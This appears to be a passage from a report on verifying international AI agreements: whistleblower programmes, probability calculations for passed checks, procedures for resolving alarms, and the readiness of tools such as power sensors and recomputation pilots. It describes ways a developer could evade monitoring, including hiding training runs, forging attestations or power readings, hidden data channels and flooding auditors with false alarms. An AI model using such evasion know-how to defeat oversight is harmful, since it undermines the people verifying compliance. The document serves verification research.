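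Financial rewards can encourage whistleblowers to come forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, pays them 10 to 30 percent of the fines their information leads to, and reported about $600 million in awards for 2023. Rewards may also encourage false accusations, so a programme should pay only when other evidence confirms the report. Someone who exposes a government's violation may also need asylum abroad. To protect trade secrets, the two sides would agree in advance on what employees may disclose. An engineer could describe a hidden training run and say where to find evidence, but could not take the model's weights out of the company.

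A developer that violates the agreement can defeat all this by telling very few people. Suppose each person who knows about the violation has an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it. If 300 people know, the chance of at least one report is 95 percent. If 20 know, it is 18 percent, and probably less in practice, because the developer would choose those 20 for their loyalty. The developer could also keep them away from the auditor's office or send impostors in their place. The auditor could search publications and social media for people the developer kept away, and the impostors might themselves report the deception.

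AI may shrink the group further by taking over engineers' work. Baker and colleagues suggest training these AI systems to refuse to help with violations and to report them. The developer could remove this behaviour, but the people who removed it would be potential whistleblowers too.

A lack of reports is weak evidence of compliance, because staff who don't call a hotline may have nothing to report or may be afraid to use it. Regular visits by staff make silence somewhat more informative, because each visitor has had a safe chance to speak.

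### How much a pass should change an estimate

In a hypothetical example, an outsider thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a developer is cheating. The auditor has a check that catches 90 percent of cheats and wrongly flags 5 percent of compliant developers.

Out of 10,000 developers like this one, 1,000 would cheat and 100 of those would pass. Of the 9,000 that comply, 8,550 would pass. After one pass, the chance that the developer is cheating is

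100 ÷ (100 + 8,550) ≈ 1.2%.

A second, independent check with the same error rates would let through 10 of the remaining 100 cheats and about 8,123 of the compliant developers. A developer that passes both checks therefore has about a 0.12 percent chance of being a cheat.

Now suppose that 50 of the 1,000 cheats know a trick that defeats both checks. Each check still misses 100 cheats, so it misses 50 of the other 950, or about 5.3 percent. If the checks are otherwise independent, both miss about three of those 950. About 53 cheats then pass both checks, and the chance of cheating after two passes is 0.64 percent, more than five times as high as it would be without the trick.

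| Checks passed | Cheats that pass, out of 1,000 | Compliant developers that pass, out of 9,000 | Chance that a developer that passed is cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10% |
| One | 100 | 8,550 | 1.2% |
| Two, independent | 10 | 8,123 | 0.12% |
| Two with a shared weakness | 53 | 8,123 | 0.64% |
| Three with the same shared weakness | 50 | 7,716 | 0.65% |
| Two with a shared weakness and one independent | 5 | 7,716 | 0.07% |

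A third check with the same weakness adds almost nothing, because almost all the cheaters who passed the first two know how to exploit it. A third check that fails for other reasons cuts the chance of cheating almost tenfold. Even an independent check that catches half of all cheaters would lower it to 0.34 percent. An auditor that already uses one power sensor would therefore probably gain more from a mediocre whistleblower programme than from a second, excellent power sensor.

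These results depend on error rates that testers have to measure. If the checks catch 50 percent of violations instead of 90, the chance of cheating is 5.5 percent after one passed check and 3 percent after two. An auditor who doesn't know which rate is right can't tell how much a pass lowers the chance of cheating. To be 95 percent confident that a check catches at least 90 percent of violations, testers would have to stage 29 violations and the check would have to catch them all. The result would apply only to the kinds of violation they staged.

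The starting estimate matters too. A rival government that initially saw a 50 percent chance that the developer was cheating would lower that to 9.5 percent after one pass and 1.1 percent after two independent ones. It might reasonably demand a third check when an observer with a lower starting estimate was already satisfied.

### Resolving an alarm

A failed check is also ambiguous. In the example, one alarm raises the chance of cheating from 10 to 67 percent, so a third of flagged developers are innocent. If the auditor ran two such checks every month, a compliant developer would have a 71 percent chance of at least one false alarm within a year.

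A workable procedure for resolving alarms could have four steps, the first two of which come from Baker and colleagues:

1. The auditor asks for an explanation. In arms control, permanent commissions of experts from both sides have been useful for settling such questions.
2. If the explanation is inadequate, the auditor makes a targeted inspection. It can re-run more of the suspicious jobs, examine more chips at the site or interview more of the people involved. The IAEA often responds to ambiguous findings by having a nuclear facility's whole inventory measured again. This is slow and expensive, which gives operators a good reason to keep their records in order.
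3. The developer has to resolve the matter by a deadline. This should be shorter than the time it would take to complete the suspected violation. The 50,000 hidden chips in an earlier example could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 58 days, so a two-month inquiry might end after the training run did. Two weeks would be safer.
4. The auditor publishes a notice saying what kind of alarm occurred, whether the developer explained it and what remains unresolved. The evidence itself can stay confidential.

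If the deadline passes, the auditor could demand more intrusive access, such as having its own experts read the code, or ask the developer to switch off the chips in question. Switching off 50,000 chips would cost $2.4 million a day at $2 per chip-hour, so the agreement should specify who pays for a false alarm.

Frequent false alarms can hide a violation. Suppose an auditor can inspect 20 alarms a week, and a secret training run has a 90 percent chance of setting one off. If there are ten false alarms that week, the auditor can inspect every alarm, so the chance of finding the run is still 90 percent. If there are 1,000, the auditor has to pick 20 alarms at random, and the chance falls to about 1.8 percent. That many false alarms is plausible, since a check on a single chip's electric current raised one after less than nine hours.

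A violator benefits from this noise and can add to it by keeping careless records or changing software without telling the auditor. To prevent this, the parties could measure a site's normal rate of unexplained alarms and investigate any large increase. If a site normally has ten a month and the alarms are independent, it would reach 25 by chance in fewer than one month in 10,000. Baker and colleagues also suggest partial penalties for ambiguous findings, so that a developer can't commit a serious violation through many small ones that are each hard to prove.

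### How close the tools are to use

In their November 2024 report, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart estimated how long each method would take to design and introduce. They had low confidence in most of the figures and assumed political will similar to that in the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Baker and colleagues described the remaining work but didn't estimate how many years it would take.

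| Method | Scher and Thiergart's estimate | Baker and colleagues' assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Less than 1 year | Relatively simple, with precedents, but of uncertain effectiveness |
| Sensors for chip activity | 1–3 years | Could fit existing chips, but technical problems remain |
| Re-running samples of work | 1–5 years | Needs better tests for code and data designed to deceive it |
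| Data centre that both sides trust | 1–6 years | Still to be built |
| Guarantee processors | 2–5 years | Strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chip |

The earliest estimated date for re-running work to be ready passed in late 2025, and the complete systems are still pilots. The estimate may still have been right, because it depended on an effort that governments never made. Baker and colleagues reported grants of just $4.1 million in 2024 for research on guarantee processors, with another $2 million to $10 million expected for related hardware in 2025. If auditors decided that they couldn't trust existing chips, replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

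Some tools already work on a small scale. The UK's AI Security Institute has used security features already built into chips in a pilot of confidential safety evaluations with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software. However, Intel reported that in 2024 people found 55 vulnerabilities in comparable technologies from Intel and AMD.

Amodo is building a pilot on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Network taps record the traffic, and DiFR checks samples of it by comparing the model's replies with a re-run. Amodo's announcement describes the equipment but reports no results from the complete system.

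Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a project to find out how such systems fail. Lucid is fitting equipment to two servers with a total of 16 H100s at a government-funded research institute, where the chips will keep doing their normal work. The equipment will test claims about where the chips are, what they are used for and which model they have loaded. It will compare signed power readings, network measurements and the chips' own attestations with a list of declared jobs.

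The institute's security experts decide how to attack the system, and Lucid doesn't see their plan in advance. They will try to forge attestations, falsify power readings, send data out by hidden routes and tamper with the hardware. The two sides agree on publication rules before testing begins, including a requirement to publish negative findings. This is much better than letting the builder choose the tests, although it still covers only the attacks that one team thinks of.

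Lucid wants to finish within 18 months, and one of its targets is to estimate computation from power use with an error of at most 10 percent. That error would be too large for a strict training limit, because if it always favoured the developer, it could hide the work of 100,000 chips in a fleet of a million, enough to reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about three days. Lucid says that the result will not be "treaty-grade" and that nobody knows how to scale the system from two servers to 100,000 chips. It also relays a progress report in which Amodo rated the security of re-running facilities, the installation of taps and physical security as "not on track". According to that report, attempts to break recomputation systems hadn't started.

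So far, the people who invented a method have usually been the ones to report how well it works. Some of the most useful negative results came from outsiders. For example, Kimpson tested another team's power classifier, and Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested a simple alarm based on Rinberg and colleagues' method. Each test covered a single method, but a test of several methods together would also have to show whether one attack can defeat more than one of them.

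### Do partial checks help or mislead?

Some supporters of an AI slowdown think governments could verify one with existing technology. The AI Frontiers guest commentary *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes that the United States and China place inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors could question staff, examine equipment and read internal messages, code and job logs, using AI to help search them. They could also compare the chips at these companies with chip makers' production and sales records.

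The plan gives up most of the secrecy that other schemes try to protect. The commentary argues that the loss would be small because AI companies already leak so much and are so easy for governments to spy on. That may be true of research ideas that employees take with them when they change jobs. The argument is less convincing for the weights of an unreleased model or for military work. A government also doesn't have to hand over secrets just because a rival might eventually steal them.

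The inspectors might also see less than the plan suggests. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Effective AI Governance Requires Verification* (2025) points out that without special tools, a person standing next to a computer learns almost nothing about what it is computing. Inspectors would have the company's logs, but the company could falsify them. It would then have to keep them consistent with its staff's messages, accounts and daily work, which would be much harder for a project involving hundreds of people than for one involving 20.

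Sceptics worry that incomplete checks will create confidence they haven't earned. The essay *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* considers data centres that claim only to serve finished models. Its author would be confident that verification substantially slowed training there only if it met at least one of three conditions:

- The developer can prove that declared work accounts for more than 95 percent of the computation.
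- Someone erases the chips' memory every few minutes, which would make it hard to continue a secret training run.
- Re-running replies limits the capacity for hidden data to less than 0.01 percent.

The author knew of no prototype that met any of them. Rinberg and colleagues' method, described earlier, limited hidden data to less than 0.5 percent. If the two percentages measure the same thing, that limit is 50 times too high.

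Suppose governments believe that a check catches 90 percent of cheats when it really catches 20. After a pass, they would put the chance of cheating at 1.2 percent when it is really 8.6 percent. The check still provides a little information, but the exaggerated catch rate does harm because it might persuade a government to slow its own companies or give up other sources of evidence. Auditors should therefore publish how they measured the rate and who tried to defeat the check, just as assurance levels show which kinds of deception an audit could have missed.

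Weak checks can still deter cheating. If a check catches 30 percent of cheats, a pass lowers an auditor's estimate of the chance of cheating only from 10 to 7.6 percent. But a developer that would lose $10 billion if caught faces an expected loss of $3 billion from cheating, which is more than many violations would be worth. This deterrent works best against companies that courts or customers can punish. A government that expects a decisive military advantage may accept a 30 percent risk of exposure.

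*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* says that its proposed treaty would be technically sufficient today, although advances in AI could weaken it. The treaty would require countries to switch off hardware that cannot be verified, which partly makes up for the weakness of current checks. A less restrictive agreement would leave more chips running and carry a greater risk of undetected cheating.

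Partial checks are good enough now for some agreements, especially those that a country could leave without lasting harm if it discovered cheating. They could reasonably support a six-month cap on research compute, renewable only if new tests are passed. Partial checks are a poor basis for an agreement that would leave one side permanently behind if the other broke it.
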